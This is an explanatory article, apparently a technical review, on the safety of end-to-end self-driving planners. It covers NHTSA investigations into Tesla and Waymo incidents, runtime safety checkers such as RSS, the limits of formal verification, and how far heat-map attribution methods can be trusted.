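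NHTSA was still gathering evidence for its investigation in July 2026. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asked Tesla why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked what Tesla had done to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and what trade-offs this involved. A detector with a higher warning threshold will interrupt fewer ordinary drives, but it may also fail to warn the driver in real fog. NHTSA also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of camera-only sensing. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents. Tesla had until 12 August to reply.

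The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for every crash in which FSD was on at any point in the 15 seconds before impact, a wider window than the five seconds Tesla uses for its published statistics.

The software's design also changed over the period of these crashes. NHTSA treats "FSD Beta" and "FSD (Supervised)" as one system, but the fatal crash happened before version 12 brought an end-to-end network to customers' cars in 2024, so the car was probably running the older software, which used hand-written planning code.

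### Red lights and oncoming lanes

NHTSA opened the second investigation on 7 October 2025. It covers about 2.88 million vehicles, and the 58 reports at opening included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) sorts most of the reports by type:

| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
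|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light, or displaying the wrong signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an oncoming lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The rows overlap because some complaints allege more than one failure. Four of the six red-light crashes caused injuries.

By 3 December the total had risen to 80, made up of 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) describes a rise from 58 to 62, but the 58 includes all reports and the 62 only complaints. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions.

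A car may run a red light for several reasons. The network may mistake the red light for a green one. It may detect the red light but match it to the wrong lane. Or it may get both right and still output a trajectory through the junction, perhaps because it has learned to pull away when the car alongside does. Only the last is purely a planning error, but a bystander would see the same behaviour in all three cases.

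The reports hint at more than one cause. Some drivers said the car's screen showed the wrong signal, which points to a perception error. This isn't conclusive, because a jointly trained planner can depend on internal features that the screen doesn't show. But at least some of the cars appear to have stopped fully at the light before driving into the junction. That suggests the system had detected the red light, although a car may also stop for the vehicle in front, or misread a later change of signal.

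Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to think the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there, but NHTSA doesn't say what the company did. A correction to the map would suggest a different cause than retraining on new examples would.

In its December letter, NHTSA asked about perception and planning separately. For each crash, it requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including how FSD had classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether the classifications were correct, whether they conflicted with the map, and what manoeuvre FSD had planned. A record showing that FSD had correctly classified a red light but planned to cross anyway would be good evidence of a planning error. The allegations and crash reports that NHTSA has described don't provide that evidence.

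NHTSA is also examining whether drivers could have intervened. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible for obeying the law. But some complaints allege that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do, and in some incidents it appeared to move into an oncoming lane with so little notice that even an attentive driver may not have had time to intervene.

### Recent allegations about Tesla

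On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 Model Y cars and Cybercabs. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes, and the petitioner supplied three links to video footage. Opening a petition means only that NHTSA will decide whether to grant the request for an investigation. If the claim is true, the cars may have missed the signs, failed to recognise that the lower limit was in force at that hour, or planned too high a speed despite having the right limit.

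Four days later, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure marked by cones, flares and emergency lights in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring both officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators haven't confirmed this, although they could use the car's logs to do so. Until they confirm that FSD was engaged, the crash can't be treated as evidence about the planner.

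In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in federal filings. Autopilot is Tesla's older and simpler driver-assistance system, so the headline combines two products. A report that either system was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash, and redactions in the records limit what outsiders can check.

### Waymo and the school buses

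US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until it has finished loading or unloading. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near children getting off, and drove away past the bus's extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

Comparing this case with Tesla's can't show which architecture is more dangerous. Waymo, which doesn't describe its system as purely end-to-end, had about 3,000 cars affected, all able to drive without a human. Tesla has about a thousand times as many cars with FSD, each with a driver who may prevent a violation or may fail to pay attention. Violations also aren't equally likely to be reported. The bus in one of the Austin incidents below carried cameras designed to photograph passing cars, while many FSD reports depend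 on an owner choosing to complain.

Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car could slow or stop for a school bus, wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

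On this account, the fault lay in the prediction and in a plan that put clearing the way above staying stopped. The car had detected the bus, since it had already responded to it. The feature was older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before, but a change to another part of the system had made it unsafe.

Waymo updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November so that the cars would no longer prioritise clearing the way over waiting for the bus. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. No car had to go to a garage for the recall, because Waymo owns the fleet and had already installed the new software when it filed the report.

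But the violations continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 by the time of the recall, five of them after a 5 November letter from Waymo about its software updates. Some of the cars in those five incidents might not yet have received the update, but that can't explain the later incidents. NHTSA (2026) found that most of the incidents its investigation identified happened after 17 November 2025.

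One of these incidents appears to have had a different cause from the one in the recall report. On the morning of 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. This is the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause.

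The question suggests that the perception system had detected a possible school bus but had not determined whether its signals were active. A human then gave the wrong answer, and Waymo's designers had allowed that answer to release a car that was already stopped in the right place. Correcting the feature for priority vehicles would not have prevented this.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had fixed the defect and what had caused the later incidents. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many violations occurred.

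### Children, floodwater and roadworks

Sometimes the fault may be a car's speed as it approaches a danger it can't yet detect. In January 2026, NHTSA began investigating a driverless Waymo car that had struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car showed appropriate caution, given its proximity to the school at drop-off time and the number of children who might be nearby. A system might detect a child the instant she comes into view and still be travelling too fast to stop, which would be a planning error without any perception error.

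On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a failure to stop after detecting such water on faster roads, so the main fault came after detection. Perception may still have contributed if the system underestimated the depth. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

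Even a maker with full access to its own logs may not identify a single cause. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix without recognising the signs. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the May events to the system putting too much weight on avoiding other motorway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error. Waymo may know which applied to each car, but the public report doesn't specify.

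Waymo suspended motorway driving and changed the software for both. The update improves recognition of construction zones and gives them higher priority than other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that it may be in one, which reduces the danger even if the system isn't certain.

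## Can safety checks around the planner make it safe?

Waymo changed its software after its cars had entered construction zones, but developers can also guard against failures in advance. Many, including Waymo, put a separate checker between the planner and the controls. The checker rejects or replaces any trajectory that breaks a set limit, such as a minimum following distance. The planner remains just as hard to verify, but if the checker is much simpler than the planner, engineers have a better chance of showing that the checker works.

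### Why standard safety methods fit badly

Conventional safety engineering starts with a written requirement, such as how quickly the brakes must reach a certain force. Engineers trace the requirement to the parts that fulfil it, test each part, and then test them together. An end-to-end planner trained to match human driving has no such requirement for how far from a pedestrian at a zebra crossing the car must stop. Engineers can write one for the whole car, but they can't point to the part of the network that fulfils it. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), who directs onboard autonomy at General Motors (GM), similarly argues that systematic testing and debugging become harder without clear boundaries between components.

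ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, deals with hardware failures and software bugs. It defines Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, sets target failure rates for hardware, and requires developers to trace software requirements to safety goals. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a car with no such faults can still crash because it makes bad decisions. For example, a planner that drives on at the crossing may be running as its engineers built it, on a working chip.

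In 2017 there was apparently no standard for the safety of a car's decisions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, now covers harm that a system can cause when nothing in it has broken, such as a crash after low sun dazzles a camera. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, including ones they haven't yet thought of, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance specific to AI, for example on training data and on monitoring after release. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, calls for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. It doesn't prescribe a design or a number of test miles. Developers of end-to-end planners can follow these standards, but the standards don't supply a method for proving that a large network will plan safely in untested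 scenes.

### What engineers can and can't prove

Formal verification means trying to prove mathematically that a system behaves correctly for every input in a defined set. The first obstacle for a neural network is the number of cases. Many networks are built from units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. If an engineer knows which side of zero each unit's input is on, the network reduces to a simple linear function that she can check. But over a range of images, each unit whose input could be on either side doubles the number of cases. Twenty such units give about a million cases, and 300 give about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

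Verification tools avoid most of this work by calculating limits for many cases at once. But these limits tend to get looser with each layer, and a loose limit may fail to prove a property that the network has. Exact methods become impractical for networks far smaller than Alpamayo 1, the version of its driving model that Nvidia released to researchers. Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*.

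The other obstacle is defining the inputs that a proof should cover, and faster computers wouldn't remove it. Given a photograph of a woman at the kerb who is about to cross, an engineer can define the set of all images that differ from it by at most 1% in the brightness of each pixel. A proof for that set wouldn't cover the same woman in a different coat, and the engineer has no formula for the set of all images in which a woman at the kerb is about to cross.

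It is much easier to prove things about written rules than about an end-to-end planner. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies a set of rules for keeping a safe distance, with separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and cars approaching each other. The proofs apply to the rules and to a simplified model of how cars move. A planner benefits only if something forces its trajectories to obey those rules.

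### A provable following distance

The rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. They wanted a proof of safety partly because they doubted that simulation could replace one. A simulator may predict one planner's crash rate accurately, but a new planner might very occasionally make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers don't react as confused humans would, the test will miss any resulting crash.

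Consider one car following another in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating until its system responds, and then brakes only gently. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\,\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

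Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, and $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², a minimum braking rate of 4 m/s² and a maximum braking rate of 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.5 + 0.375 metres before it responds, by which time it is travelling at 16.5 m/s. It then needs $16.5^2 / 8 = 34.0$ metres to stop. The front car stops in $15^2 / 16 = 14.1$ metres, so

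$$d_{\min} = 7.5 + 0.375 + 34.0 - 14.1 \approx 27.8 \text{ metres}$$

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one works step by step. As long as the gap is larger than $d_{\min}$, the cars aren't touching. When the gap shrinks to $d_{\min}$, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response: accelerate at no more than 3 m/s² for half a second, then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula for $d_{\min}$ accounts for this response, so the rear car always has enough room. A stopped car may start again only when the gap is safe, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap shrinks to $d_{\min}$.

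The checker can also treat each neighbouring car separately, so it doesn't have to work through every combination of what the cars might do. If one car leaves room for gentle acceleration and another makes braking necessary, the checker applies the stricter limit.

These results depend on the assumed values. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 11.3 metres, and a rear car that started 27.8 metres behind and brakes at the minimum rate hits it at about 4.7 m/s (17 km/h). Engineers could assume that the front car brakes harder, but that lengthens the required gap. With no upper limit on the front car's braking, the last term disappears and the gap grows to 41.9 metres, as if every moving car ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent normal traffic flow. They suggest that regulators choose reasonable values, which could differ for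 wet or icy roads.

The full model also includes rules on cutting in, giving way, limited visibility, and avoiding a crash whenever that wouldn't cause another. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* claims that a car using RSS with any planner will never cause an accident. "Cause" has a narrow meaning here, because RSS itself defines who is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from driving into it.

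The guarantee also depends on correct measurements. If the front car is travelling at 10 m/s but the system measures 15 m/s, the checker accepts a gap of 27.8 metres when the true safe gap is 35.7 metres. If perception misses the front car, the checker sets no limit for it.

### Where the checker gets its information

A checker is most useful when it doesn't fail at the same moments as the planner. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once every 10,000 hours and the checker misses one dangerous trajectory in 1,000. If their failures are independent, a dangerous trajectory gets through once every 10 million hours. But if a tenth of the dangerous trajectories occur because glare has hidden a car from cameras that the checker also relies on, and the checker misses all of those, one gets through about every 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

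Such shared failures are possible in GM's design. Agarwal argues that guardrails make a pure end-to-end planner safer, but that engineers still can't see how it reached a plan and that it isn't much easier to validate. GM's "compound AI" therefore adds readable outputs while keeping end-to-end training. Shared sensor layers feed decoders that produce object tracks and a map. The trajectory generator receives these outputs along with the learned features, and guardrails check its trajectories against physics, drivable space and safety margins. But the guardrails can use the same decoders as the planner, so if the shared layers miss a cyclist, she may be missing from both the plan and the check. Agarwal doesn't give any test results for the design.

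Waymo calls its validation layer independent and a hard backstop, but also describes it as AI-based, with techniques that include reinforcement learning and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI". To the extent that the layer is learned, it is hard to verify for some of the same reasons as the planner. Its inputs also may not be fully separate from the planner. In Waymo's 2025 account of its system, the decoder that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. Waymo doesn't say how heavily the layer relies on those signals or how often it overrides the planner.

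Mobileye keeps more of the traditional structure. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes perception, planning and actuation as layers that engineers develop independently, with cameras, radar and lidar as separate sources of information. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect each object, so that a single failure doesn't hide it. According to Mobileye, RSS runs as a separate layer from the AI that makes the driving decisions and is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same limits. This makes RSS much easier to verify than a learned checker, though its inputs still come from learned perception.

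Nvidia duplicates more of the system. Its driving software has an end-to-end stack, which runs Alpamayo, and a second perception and planning stack that Nvidia describes as safety-certified. Nvidia says the two run in parallel in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where the second uses classical methods to provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. This is the clearest separation among the four designs, because the second stack can detect a cyclist whom the end-to-end network has missed. The CLA has won a top award from Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-test programme, but it covers the whole car's safety and doesn't show how often one stack has corrected the other.

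### The case for fewer hand-built parts

Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo, because it has a long head start in testing. Waymo's experience is useful evidence, but a comparison of the same planner with and without the validation layer would be stronger.

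Tesla replies that hand-written parts cause failures of their own. Elluswamy concedes that Tesla's old modular system was "so much easier to debug", but says the company found that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. In his October 2025 keynote, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, he also argued that the interface between perception and planning loses information.

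Both objections can apply to a checker. A strict rule against crossing a solid line would leave a car stuck behind a broken-down van. An engineer can write an exception for stationary vehicles, but must then distinguish a breakdown from a traffic jam. And if the checker receives only object boxes, it can't use the turn of a pedestrian's shoulders. But a checker has an easier job than a planner, because it only has to identify unacceptable trajectories, not choose the best one. Elluswamy's strong argument against writing a whole driving policy by hand is much weaker when applied to enforcing a minimum following distance.

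Wayve's Kendall told Fortune (2025) that engineers don't hand-program any of the car's choices of speed or lane. But he accepts, in an interview with Sequoia Capital, that more data alone won't remove hallucinations and that an end-to-end design must also be functionally safe. He and Waymo therefore disagree more about how much of the car's behavior engineers should specify than about the need for safeguards.

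The companies' labels exaggerate the difference. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a Mobileye presentation by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, groups Waymo with Mobileye as compound AI and lists Tesla as end-to-end. Yet Waymo trains its model end to end, and Tesla's cars may have internal structure that the company hasn't described. For safety, it matters more whether anything in the car can block a dangerous trajectory. Tesla hasn't published enough for outsiders to judge that.

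### Choosing a safer trajectory

If a checker rejects a trajectory, the car needs another one. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) uses the planner itself to generate the alternatives. It builds on DiffusionDrive, a planner that starts from a few typical trajectories with random noise added and removes the noise in two steps to fit the scene. DiffusionDrive averages 88.1 on NAVSIM, the open-loop benchmark that gives a plan zero for serious violations. But it scored zero in 653 of 12,146 test scenes, and in 448 of those its plan left the drivable area.

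The researchers changed the training first. They added penalties for leaving the drivable area, for sudden changes in motion and for coming too close to other road users. For a single scene, the last of these is

$$L_{\text{Col}} = \frac{1}{T\,N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(0,\; d_{\text{col}} - d_{t,n})$$

where $d_{t,n}$ is the distance between the planned position at time $t$ and road user $n$, and $d_{\text{col}}$ is the distance below which the penalty applies. If that threshold were 2 metres, a planned position 1.5 metres from a pedestrian would add 0.5 to the sum, and one 3 metres away would add nothing. They also added a small layer that predicts where other road users will go, because DiffusionDrive estimates only their current positions.

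Once trained, the system makes variants of the planner's top-ranked trajectory by changing the heading and speed by 5% and shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. It adds the planner's second- and third-ranked trajectories, scores every candidate for safety using the map and the predicted movements, and outputs the safest. The idea is that a small change is often enough to make a trajectory safe, since a difference of about a metre over four seconds can keep a car on the road.

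| NAVSIM result | DiffusionDrive | DriveSafer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 88.1 | 90.3 |
| Progress | 82.2 | 84.4 |
| Collision score (higher is better) | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Scenes scoring zero | 653 | 340 |
| Of these, plan left the drivable area | 448 | 154 |
| Of these, other causes only | 205 | 186 |

DriveSafer reduced the number of zero scores by 48%, but almost all of the improvement came from keeping the car on the road. Other failures, such as hitting a road user, fell by only 9%. DriveSafer can get the exact edge of the road from the map, but it has to predict where a pedestrian will be in two seconds.

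The comparison also favours DriveSafer because it chooses a trajectory using the map that NAVSIM uses to decide whether a plan has left the road, whereas DiffusionDrive plans from camera and lidar data. A real car would need an accurate map and would have to know its position to within less than a lane's width, which Sural and Rajkumar assume. They didn't report separate results for the new training and the new selection step, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. They haven't yet tested the system on a road. DriveSafer also can't reject all the candidates, so it outputs the safest one even if every candidate would hit someone.

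### Missing rules and needless stops

Even a working checker enforces only the limits its designers gave it. Waymo had described its validation layer by December 2025, but the following spring its cars drove into floodwater and coned-off motorway lanes. The layer may have lacked a suitable rule, or received wrong information about the depth of the water or the meaning of the cones. Correcting for one hazard can also create another. UniAD's collision-avoidance step reduced collisions with road users but sent far more of its plans over the kerb.

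Adding rules and tightening limits makes the checker more likely to reject a safe trajectory. Suppose it examines ten trajectories a second, or 36,000 an hour, and wrongly rejects one in a million. Each car then brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours, and a fleet of 3,000 cars does so more than 100 times an hour. If a driver is following one second behind at 15 m/s, she is 15 metres back and will travel that far before braking if she takes a second to react. Under RSS, she would be responsible for the crash, but that wouldn't make it less harmful. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the car brakes, but the car will then react later, or not at all, to some real dangers.

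Braking isn't always a safe fallback. A car that stops in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing risks being hit. To reach the hard shoulder instead, it needs to detect a gap, predict the traffic in the next lane and plan a path across it. The fallback then becomes a second planner, and engineers have to show that it is safe too.

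## What do heat maps and intermediate outputs reveal?

A safety checker can block a dangerous trajectory without showing why the planner proposed it. To look for the reason, engineers often start with a heat map, which colours each part of the camera image by how much it contributed to the output. Researchers call this kind of scoring "attribution".

If the car brakes at the zebra crossing, the heat map might be brightest over the woman, the painted stripes or a van parked behind her. An engineer would draw a different conclusion from each, but first needs to know what the colours measure, because methods that produce similar-looking maps can compute quite different things.

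### Three ways to make a heat map

Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. For an output $S$ and an image $x$, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the basic version as

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

A planner outputs many positions, so engineers have to choose a single number for $S$, such as the planned speed after two seconds. The calculation is fast because it takes only one backward pass through the network.

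Small changes can be misleading, though. Suppose the braking command grows with the visual evidence $x$ for a pedestrian until it reaches its maximum, so $S = \min(x, 1)$. If $x$ is 3, the car brakes fully, but the gradient is zero because slightly weaker evidence would produce the same braking. The map is dark over the very person the car is braking for. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank baseline image $b$ to the real one. The score of pixel $i$ is

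$$A_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|_{b + t(x - b)} dt$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. Its average is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives a score of 1, which accounts for the whole braking command.

Perturbation methods change part of the image and run the planner again. If hiding the woman moves the planned path by three metres and hiding the van moves it by five centimetres, she gets the higher score. This measures an actual effect on the output, but it takes many runs and creates images unlike any in the training data. A grey patch in the road may change the plan because it looks like an obstacle, regardless of what it covers.

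Attention maps show weights that the network calculates while it is working. A network with attention gives each image location $i$ a score $f_i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j)}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights determine how strongly each location's features pass to the next layer, and engineers can read them without extra computation. But later layers may not use those features, so a location can have a large weight and no effect on the trajectory.

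### From PilotNet to causal tests

Nvidia's 2016 steering network, later named PilotNet, was an early subject for these maps. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) used a simple method based on activations, the values that the network's units output. The method averages the activations in each layer. Starting from the deepest layer, it enlarges the average to match the layer below, multiplies it by that layer's average, and repeats this down to the image. A spot stays bright only if every layer is active there.

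The maps highlighted lane lines, the bases of parked cars and the grass at the edge of an unmarked road. One highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, although as far as the researchers knew, the training data included no vehicles of that kind. Another left out the line of a pedestrian crossing. That omission makes sense for a network that only steers, but it would be alarming in a planner that also controls the brakes.

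Activity in a region doesn't prove that the region affects steering, so Bojarski and colleagues took 200 images, cut out the highlighted areas with a 30-pixel margin, and shifted them sideways. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This supports the maps as a whole, but because they shifted all the highlighted areas together, the test can't show whether any particular object, such as the construction vehicle, affected the steering.

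Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a steering network with attention over a 10-by-20 grid of locations, using about 16 hours of driving from three datasets. They used a clustering program to group the bright parts of each attention map into blobs. They then blacked out the blobs in the camera image one at a time and measured whether the steering prediction got worse.

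Kim and Canny found that 62% and 58% of the blobs in their attention maps had no causal effect on the network's output in the two datasets for which they report the result. They don't regard this as a fault in the network, because attention has to select anything that might matter, such as bushes where road signs often stand, before later layers can rule it out. But most of the blobs on the raw map would have misled a passenger about why the car acted as it did, so Kim and Canny removed those with no causal effect before displaying the map.

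*Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding ordinary attention to ChauffeurNet, Waymo's imitation-trained planner, produced attention maps too diffuse to make the planner more interpretable.

Researchers still use attention maps to describe planners. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) measures how much attention falls on traffic-critical objects and finds that its own planner attends to them more than a baseline does. This alone doesn't show that the objects influence the planned path. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) is more careful and describes its selected maps as showing where the planner reads, not what causes its output.

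A recent planner did better in a causal test, which showed that its attention does track what the path depends on. In *VLG-Drive*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided the input from three cameras into a grid of cells. They took the 5% of cells with the most attention, replaced their features with the average for the same camera, and recalculated the path. The path's points moved by 0.717 metres on average, compared with 0.066 metres for the same number of random cells and 0.0009 metres for the 5% with the least attention.

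However, the test used only 12 scenes and altered internal features instead of pixels. Part of each cell's content comes from a language model that has already mixed information from different parts of the images and the text prompt. A cell that covers the kerb may therefore contain information about a pedestrian elsewhere, and the map can't show where that information came from.

### Maps that don't depend on the network

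Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests of whether a heat map depends on what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change completely. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on correct labels.

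They ran the tests on image classifiers, and the results varied by method:

| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity to each pixel | Map changes, as it should |
| GradCAM | Sensitivity to the last convolutional layer's features | Map changes, as it should |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative values set to zero on the way back | Almost no change with random weights |
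| Guided GradCAM | Product of GradCAM and guided backpropagation | Almost no change with random weights |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient averaged along a path from a baseline | Positive and negative scores change, but the map looks similar |

The outline of a bird remained visible in the integrated gradients heat map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network's layers. The map's values had changed a great deal, but a person comparing it with the original map could easily have missed the difference.

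Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which is untrained and independent of any classifier. Its output closely resembled some of the heat maps. This resemblance is a particular danger in driving, where kerbs, lane lines, vehicles and people all have strong edges. A method that only traces edges will highlight the things a good driver looks at, even if the planner ignores them.

Passing the tests shows only that a heat map depends on the network in some way, and a failure may partly reflect how researchers set up the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a later version of the tests that uses images combining several objects, and guided backpropagation passes it. The paper also cites work that found common measures of a map's faithfulness unreliable.

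Even a faithful heat map of a camera image can mislead engineers about what a planner relies on, because they usually rescale the scores so that the brightest spot is always equally bright. VAD's path changed far more when Li and colleagues halved its speed reading than when they blanked every camera. A rescaled heat map of VAD's camera images would still have bright spots, but it would not show that the speed reading mattered more.

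### Does the trajectory depend on the readable output?

Some planners also produce outputs that people can read directly, such as detected objects, an occupancy map (where the network predicts something will be) or a cost map (how bad it would be for the car to be in each place). *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) calls such outputs indispensable for diagnosing failures. An error in an output can explain a bad plan if the planner calculates the trajectory from that output. But if the network only produces the output alongside the trajectory, the output may be accurate even when the plan is dangerous.

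Uber's research group built a planner with both kinds. It is designed to choose the sampled trajectory with the lowest total cost on a predicted cost map, and it is also trained to detect objects. Suppose that, at the zebra crossing, the four positions on the path that drives on have costs of 1, 2, 9 and 8, for a total of 20. The positions on the braking path cost 1, 2, 3 and 2, for a total of 8, so the car brakes. If an engineer changes the 9 and the 8 to 1, driving on costs only 5 and the planner chooses it. This shows that those two costs caused the braking, but not why the network made them high. The reason could have been the woman, the stripes or a shadow. The list of detected objects can't settle that, because the planner doesn't calculate the costs from it.

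InterFuser, a planner for the CARLA simulator, also depends on a readable output. It sets the car's speed using a predicted map of nearby objects and a forecast of their movement, according to *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025). If the woman is missing from that map, the engineer has found a likely reason the car failed to slow down.

In many other planners, the readable outputs mainly help with training. Learning to label the road and detect vehicles trains the shared image layers to preserve useful information, and engineers can then delete the labelling layers without changing the trajectory. The benefit varies. *PRIX* (2025) reports a NAVSIM score of 70.4 for its planner when trained on planning alone, and each perception task added to the training raised the score. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better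 End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026), the TransFuser planner had an extended NAVSIM score of 83.6 with such tasks and 82.6 without. *S2Planner* reports a lower score after adding one labelling task, although the paper cautions that a single comparison doesn't show that such tasks are generally unnecessary.

More accurate intermediate outputs don't guarantee better plans. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) compares several ways of pretraining a small version of VAD. The version with the lowest planning error and fewest collisions had a less accurate map, and worse motion forecasts on some measures, than versions that planned worse.

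A direct way to test whether a planner depends on its intermediate outputs is to switch them off. *MAP* (2025) switched off the perception modules of a baseline planner and found only a marginal loss in performance. The paper suggests that the baseline's design failed to make good use of them. But the paper's own planner, which leaves out tracking, motion prediction and occupancy, has a relatively poor collision rate, and the paper suggests that leaving them out is the main reason. The modules may have mattered only in the few scenes where the car had to avoid someone, and those scenes barely affect average performance.

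### Training for clearer maps

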